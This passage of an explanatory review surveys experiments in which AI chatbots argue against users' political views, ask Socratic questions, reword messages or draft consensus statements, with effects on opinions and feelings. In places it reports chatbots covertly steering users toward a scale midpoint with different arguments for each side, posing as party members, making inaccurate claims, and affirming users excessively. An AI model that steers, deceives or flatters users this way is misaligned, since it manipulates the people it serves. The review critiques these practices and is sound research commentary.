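The failure to strengthen anyone's views fits the result for Walter's control chatbot, but not Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreeable chatbots made people more certain. One possible reason is that people who are already confident can lose more certainty than they can gain. Walter's participants were about 76% certain on average before they talked to the chatbot, so their average certainty could fall by 76 points but rise by only 24.

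### Effects on feelings

Hruschka and Appel varied their chatbot's manner as well as its topic. One version made its counter-arguments bluntly, while another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. Both moderated participants' opinions by about the same amount.

The receptive and blunt chatbots had very different effects on how people felt about those who disagreed with them. On the feeling thermometer, people who had talked with the receptive, questioning chatbot were 0.23 standard deviations warmer towards those people than the control group, which had chatted about firefighters. They were 0.55 standard deviations warmer than people who had talked with the blunt chatbot, which implies that the blunt chatbot left people colder than the control chat did. A tactless assistant could therefore reduce issue polarisation while increasing affective polarisation,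 like the uncle in Coppock's Thanksgiving example.

The receptive chatbot also made participants 0.29 standard deviations more willing to talk with a human opponent than the blunt one did. Participants' own language became more receptive during the conversation with the chatbot, but not when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* similarly reports that counter-arguments written by a language model made people more open to other views if the arguments were respectful and used evidence instead of emotion. Opinions on the issue did not change.

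People do not automatically respect their opponents more when their own opinions move closer to their opponents' views. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. Participants gave more favourable answers only after the conversations about schools, in which the chatbot often argued for tolerance. Walter's Ukraine chatbot did not change participants' feelings towards their opponents, although participants said they understood them better.

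### Breaking the link between party and opinion

Kim and colleagues thought that political conversations might change feelings most when they contradict people's expectations about the parties. A Democrat who argues with a Republican about guns learns little about Republicans that she didn't already assume. She may learn more from a Republican who agrees with her or a Democrat who disagrees.

To test this, they varied the chatbot's party and its stance separately, which gave four combinations. They also asked participants where they thought each party stood on the issue. The table compares the two combinations that went against expectations with a chatbot from the participants' own party that agreed with them. All scales have 100 points.

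| Change in | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | -3.1 | -5.3 |
| Warmth towards own party | -2.3 | -1.0 |
| Warmth towards the other party | No clear change | +4.3 |
| Perceived gap between the parties | -4.6 | -9.6 |

Affective polarisation fell in two ways. Disagreement from a member of people's own party made them feel less attached to that party and see its position as further from their own. Agreement from a member of the other party made them feel warmer towards that party and see its position as 11.3 points closer to theirs. Among Republicans, only agreement from a member of the other party had a significant effect.

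A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants also reduced their affective polarisation, by 3.0 points. But the effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. The researchers suspect the effect came partly from their instruction to keep the conversation civil.

The chatbot that reduced polarisation most was therefore one that agreed with the user. An ordinary assistant can't copy it without pretending to belong to a party, but it could report how many Republicans support a particular gun law, or how many Democrats oppose it. This would challenge the same expectation without deception, although Kim and colleagues did not test it.

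### Whether it helps to be an AI

People may also be more willing to listen to an opposing argument if they think it came from an AI. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek tested this in four experiments with 2,116 participants (*Receptive to AI*, 2025). Everyone in an experiment read the same counter-argument, but the researchers attributed it either to an AI model or to a human source, such as an expert, a social media influencer or an advocacy group. Participants thought the AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them, and were more receptive to its message.

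In the experiment on gun control, people who thought an AI had written the message rated the other side at 40.5 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 among those who thought an advocacy group had written it. Every participant received a message, so the difference may have arisen because believing it came from an advocacy group lowered ratings, rather than because believing it came from an AI raised them.

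Other researchers have found no such advantage. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) report that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the other side's outlets. Tech Policy Press describes a study in which ChatGPT was persuasive whether participants believed they were talking to an expert, an AI or a layperson. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. A simple warning can also undermine a chatbot's apparent neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison made a chatbot less persuasive by telling people that it was politically biased.

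### Size and persistence

| Experiment | Comparison group | Opinions | Feelings | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hruschka and Appel | Chat about firefighters | Extremity down about 0.3 points out of 5 | Warmer if the chatbot was receptive, colder if it was blunt | None reported |
| Walter, Ukraine | Chatbot that agreed | 0.39 points closer to the midpoint of a 7-point scale | No warmer, but more understanding | Effect on opinions remained after a month |
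| Sevi and Mekik | Neutral conversation | Confidence down about 4 percentage points | Not reported | Effect remained after 10–21 days |
| Argyle and colleagues | Control messages and chats | 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the argument | More respect only after conversations about schools | None reported |
| Kim and colleagues | Agreeing chatbot from own party | No measurable change | Party warmth gap down 3 to 5 points | Effect on feelings gone after a month |

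The effects on feelings are about the same size as those found in earlier research. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies, most of which did not involve chatbots. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Kim's most successful chatbot made people 4.3 points warmer towards the other party.

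Kim and colleagues surveyed 82% of their participants again after at least four weeks. Only one effect remained: people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood argues that it will stay hard to change individuals while politicians and the media profit from outrage.

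The effects on opinions and certainty seem to last longer than the effects on warmth, though only two experiments support this. People may remember a fact or an objection from an argument, while the next month of political news may reduce the warmth they felt after a pleasant conversation.

Opinions may also be harder to move on issues that people choose for themselves. Walter and Argyle's team chose the issues and changed people's opinions about them. Kim's team let participants choose from a list, and *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* used issues that participants considered important. Neither study found a measurable change in opinions. People presumably know and care more about such issues, which are also the ones they would be most likely to raise with an assistant. However, Kim's team measured opinion change by asking people whether they still agreed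 with a summary of their own statement, and few people would reject a summary minutes after approving it.

### The problem with the midpoint

Walter's chatbot argued equally hard against supporters and opponents of American aid to Ukraine, but it used different arguments for each. For people who wanted to cut aid, its instructions included the point that the aid came to only about 0.35% of a year's GDP. For people who wanted to increase it, they included the point that the United States had already provided $175 billion. These figures count different things, since 0.35% of GDP was about $80 billion.

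Each figure may be accurate, but two friends who compared their conversations would have good reason to feel manipulated. The chatbot told participants that it favoured the current level of support, but they couldn't see that it had instructions to bring them to the midpoint wherever they started, or that people on the other side were hearing the opposite case. An assistant that did this unasked would break OpenAI's rule against steering users and ignore Anthropic's advice not to push people to change their minds.

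Walter defends the target by arguing that most people want less polarisation but disagree about which position everyone should move towards. The centre of the scale then seems a natural, neutral choice. It was also the most common answer before Walter excluded the people who gave it.

Popularity doesn't make a policy right, though, and the centre of a scale depends on how someone words the question. On the Ukraine scale the centre was the status quo, so the chatbot argued against everyone who wanted change. Suppose one American state requires background checks for all gun sales and another does not. If the midpoint means "keep the current law", the same chatbot will defend universal checks in the first state and oppose them in the second. On a factual question the midpoint can be false, as on a scale from "vaccines cause autism" to "vaccines do not cause autism".

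Hruschka and Appel see no value in depolarising a debate in which one side's position is racist, sexist or homophobic, and they warn that a chatbot could make the views of people who oppress a minority seem worthwhile. They therefore chose issues on which they thought moderation would help democracy. A company that did the same for an assistant with millions of users would have to make a political decision about which disputes deserve a compromise.

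### When the user asks for the other side

Most of these objections are much weaker if the user has asked to hear the case against her view. OpenAI already allows this when someone writes "Change my mind". The user knows she is getting one side, so she is unlikely to mistake it for a fair sample of the evidence, and she can stop whenever she likes. If the strongest case against her view is weak, she also gains some reason to keep it.

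An assistant can argue against a user's view at her request without anyone assuming that the midpoint is right. It has to know which view she wants to test, but not where she should end up. She might move a little, move past the midpoint, or keep her position and understand it better. If she says she has become too extreme and wants help moderating her views, she has chosen that goal herself.

Even if a user consents to a chatbot arguing against her view, its arguments should be accurate. Smithsonian Magazine reports on research from December 2025 in which the most persuasive chatbots were those that gave many facts, but the ones that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims. An assistant should therefore make the strongest case it honestly can, even though this may be less persuasive than a case that includes false claims.

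The main weakness of waiting for users to request counter-arguments is that the most entrenched people may never ask. Kim's participants were least satisfied when the chatbot disagreed with them, and Walter's enjoyed the persuasive chatbot less than the agreeable one. An assistant could offer a counter-argument after a two-sided answer, which the user could accept or decline. The assistant's manner would probably affect how many people came back for another, since Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to talk again with the receptive chatbot than with the blunt one (by 1.35 standard deviations).

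Walter suggests that public institutions, such as the Library of Congress, could offer chatbots designed to reduce polarisation. If such a service published its instructions, users on each side could also read the arguments it had prepared for the other.

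## Exercises and mediation in which people do the arguing

When a chatbot argues against a user's view, it does most of the arguing. In other designs, people make the arguments themselves by debating a chatbot, answering its questions, or talking to each other with its help.

Researchers who test these designs count different things as success. Suppose the woman who favours stricter gun laws discusses them with her brother, who doesn't. They might have a friendlier conversation than usual but both keep their opinions. They might agree on a statement, such as that violent people should not have guns, and still disagree about every law that could keep guns from them. Or one of them might change position. Only a change of position can reduce issue polarisation, though a friendlier conversation could reduce affective polarisation.

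### Arguing for or against one's own view

Debate teachers often make students defend a position they reject. Psychologists have found that arguments people think up themselves can change their minds more, and for longer, than arguments they hear from others. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. Of their 527 American participants, 469 exchanged arguments with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Participants were randomly assigned to argue either for or against their own view.

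The chatbot always took the opposite side to the one the person argued. A supporter of postal voting who argued for it therefore read the case against it, while one who had to argue against it read a fluent defence of her own view. Both conversations included both cases and differed only in which one the person had to make.

The researchers expected people to benefit more from arguing against their own view. Instead, those who argued for it moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side. The gap between their ratings of people who agreed and disagreed with them also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more. Zhu and colleagues think the chatbot's opposing arguments persuaded people, which makes this half of the experiment much like the tests of counter-arguments. One worrying result in this half was that support for democratic norms fell relative to people who wrote an essay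 for their own side. However, 44% of all answers before the task already had the highest possible score, so the measure could detect a fall more easily than a rise.

People who argued against their own opinion in conversation with a chatbot understood the other side's perspective less well immediately afterwards than people who did so in an essay, by 0.53 standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an apparently knowledgeable chatbot defend their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. The disadvantage was smaller when the chatbot looked for common ground instead of trying to win.

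Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session on a new topic. Among those who had argued for their own view, the improvement in feelings had disappeared. But the survey now asked about people who disagreed with them on the new topic, so the improvement in their feelings about opponents on the first topic may have lasted longer.

Those who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives in general over the two weeks after the first session, though not during it. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence because people forget their reason for dismissing it sooner than they forget the message. Participants may have remembered the arguments they had struggled to produce and forgotten the chatbot's replies.

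The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and they examined several periods without adjusting for the number of tests. A third of the participants dropped out between sessions, which left only ten essay writers for comparison. Across both sessions, the gain was not statistically significant. However, about 17% of the people told to argue against their own view with the chatbot did not, which probably made the exercise look less effective than it is.

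### Answering questions about one's reasons

A chatbot can also make people examine their views without arguing for either side. In Socratic dialogue, it asks open questions about a person's reasons. José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford University tested this with about 5,000 people in two experiments, reported in *Beyond argumentation*. The chatbot prompted people to give arguments for their own position, but supplied no outside information.

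The first experiment asked whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Braley and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, describe the plan for the comparison groups:

- people who wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI
- people whose chatbot helped them recognise and manage their feelings about the issue
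- people whose chatbot only corrected their grammar and style
- people who waited for two minutes

Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the writing task or either of the other chatbots. Simply stating reasons, calming down or using a chatbot is unlikely to explain the difference, since the other groups included people who had done each of these. Regression to the mean can't explain it either.

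The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans had agreed most beforehand. Opinions on issues people had not discussed hardly changed, and only some of the effects lasted a month.

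Views became more moderate mainly among people who were unsure of them, were easily influenced by political leaders, and had little contact with the other party. The exercise may therefore have less effect on people who are both extreme and certain.

The preregistration may also offer less protection than usual, because the researchers may already have had some data when they registered. The registry lists 6 February 2025 as the start of the first experiment and 26 February as the date of registration.

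### Reflection before a discussion

The Socratic chatbot and the writing task differed both in what they asked people to think about and in whether anyone responded. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, compared a chatbot and a writing task that used more similar questions. They assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some people talked with a neutral chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew or were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same kinds of question in writing, alone. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined a group of three to discuss a policy question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

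Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, judged by how well people justified their claims, whether they respected others and whether they looked for consensus. About 62% of these groups scored above the median group that had watched the video, where 50% would mean no difference. Writing alone did not detectably improve discussions. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed.

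The same language model, Gemma 4, asked the questions and graded the discussions, so it might have favoured a style that people had picked up from talking to it. The researchers checked its scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Better discussion did not lead to more change of opinion overall, though the chatbot made some of the change happen earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The other two groups caught up during the discussion. Between the first survey and the last, people in the three groups moved by 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale, differences that chance could easily explain.

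### Rewording messages to an opponent

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It involved 1,574 people, and paired those who wanted stricter American gun laws with those who did not. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for rewording messages before sending them. These participants could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, and they accepted about two thirds.

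Each suggestion restated what the partner had said, acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, or simply made the message more polite. Nautilus' *AI Can Help Democracy* gives "I understand that you value guns" as an example of restatement. The model was supposed to leave the argument alone, and an analysis of the messages found that their topics had not changed.

When the assistant had offered someone at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for respect and feeling understood. The partner was also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views and try to understand them, an attitude the researchers call democratic reciprocity. The gain was about 6 points in conversations that lasted long enough for four suggestions. People who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation higher, but their democratic reciprocity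 rose by a similar amount.

Opinions on gun laws shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant did not affect this shift. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to improve political conversation without pushing people towards a position. In later experiments by Argyle's team, a chatbot argued against people's views. Their opinions shifted, but their respect for opponents did not reliably increase.

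When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect. They had also measured whether people felt understood, which is easier to achieve than understanding, because someone can accept a well-worded summary of an opponent's position and send it without thinking about it.

### Statements that both sides can endorse

A mediator can instead look for something that people who disagree will both accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

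1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question.
2. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose one, much as an election would.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a figure of just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference.

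People can endorse a statement without changing their opinion. For example, people at 2 and 8 on the gun scale could both sign "The law should keep guns from dangerous people without burdening responsible owners". But Tessler and colleagues also found that participants often changed their opinions and moved closer together. Groups were less divided after mediation, while groups whose members only read each other's opinions were not.

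That comparison is good evidence that the mediation had an effect beyond that of exchanging views, but it is harder to tell why. Members may have found the statement's reasoning convincing, or they may have learned what the group would accept and adjusted to it. Deliberative polls never ask groups to agree, partly to avoid this pressure to conform.

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation doesn't have to aim at consensus. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that finding consensus is a narrower task than deliberating, which requires "a willingness to confront conflict". A system that looks for agreement could also play down minority views. The Habermas Machine did incorporate dissenting opinions,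 but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite evidence that summaries by language models in general under-represent such opinions. They prefer systems that find agreement among statements people have already written to systems that write the agreed statement for people.

Later designs have people do more of the discussing. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI drafted consensus statements between rounds of discussion, let participants vote on them, and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot could bring a wider range of arguments into a discussion even when people knew it was an AI. This may help people understand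 a disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to resolving it.

### Which explanations the experiments support

Researchers have proposed that these exercises work because people have to state their reasons, because they discover how little they know, or because they feel heard.

Stating reasons does not seem to be enough to moderate people's views. People who wrote a paragraph for their own side moderated less than those who answered Socratic questions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching a video (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.041), although this was one of many exploratory comparisons. The theory that people reason mainly to defend themselves in arguments predicts such a result, because someone thinking alone would collect support for her view and meet no objections. A chatbot's follow-up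 questions may interrupt this.

The idea about ignorance rests on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Fernbach and colleagues in which explaining step by step how a policy would work made people's positions less extreme. Listing reasons for supporting a policy doesn't require that kind of explanation. A supporter of waiting periods for gun purchases can say that they save lives without explaining what a person in despair does during the wait, or how many such people already own a gun.

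Li and colleagues' results count against this as the main explanation. People who wrote alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than those who watched the video, as one would expect if they had noticed gaps in their knowledge. Yet their positions were more extreme, and their discussions were no better. The chatbot improved discussions without lowering people's ratings of their own understanding.

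The chatbot did change how people saw their opponents. Before the group discussion, people who had used it reported more empathy with the other side and a better understanding of its reasons than people who had written alone, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Enríquez's analysis of the Socratic conversations also links moderation to considering other perspectives, but not to better arguments. Considering other perspectives is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly by randomly varying it on its own.

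The rewording experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of feeling heard, because the assistant changed the tone of messages but not their topics. The experiment did not test restatement, acknowledgement and politeness separately, so any of them could have produced the improvement. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot also improved feelings towards opponents, and they report that it increased intellectual humility.

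Making people feel heard can also backfire if it turns into approval. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI that prepared people for non-political negotiations. The AI's messages contained affirmation nearly twice as often as those of human mediators (36.6% compared with 18.9%). The issues in dispute became more important to people who had prepared with the AI and less important to those who had prepared with a human. The affirmation may not have caused this, but the researchers responded by rewriting the AI's instructions so that it challenged people more.

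### What an ordinary assistant could borrow

An assistant could ask for the user's reasons before giving the opposing case. If the woman who favours stricter gun laws asks about waiting periods, it could ask what she expects them to achieve and how. If she says they would prevent impulsive suicides, the assistant could give the best evidence against that claim instead of a general argument about liberty that she has heard before. It could also ask what she thinks a reasonable opponent would say, and add what she leaves out.

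The experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the assistant should make the opposing case itself. Asking the user to argue against her own view while the assistant defended it was less effective, at least at first. If she wants to practise making the other side's case, the assistant should help her improve it without praising her real opinion.

Asking users for their reasons reveals their beliefs to the assistant. Models tend to tailor their answers to those beliefs, so a question meant to help users examine their views could produce an answer that flatters those views. A company could have the model draft the two-sided answer before it receives the users' reasons, then add a reply to them. None of these experiments compared two-sided answers with and without such questions first.

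Many users would also find the questions tiresome. Researchers paid participants to spend several minutes on them, but someone who asks an assistant about gun laws usually wants an answer. Li and colleagues point out that their chatbot was designed for reflection, whereas commercial assistants are designed to answer. A dedicated service may suit the exercise better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2025 Washington, D.C. adopted deliberation.io, a platform for public discussion whose tools include Socratic dialogue.

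Rewording is easier for an assistant to adopt. When the woman asks for a message to persuade her brother, the assistant could suggest an opening that restates his concern accurately, and leave her to decide whether to use it. But it can't mediate between them if it hears only from her, since it would have to guess his opinion and whether he accepted the result. It also can't replace their conversation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, even the groups that had spent their seven minutes watching an unrelated video moved closer together once they started talking.
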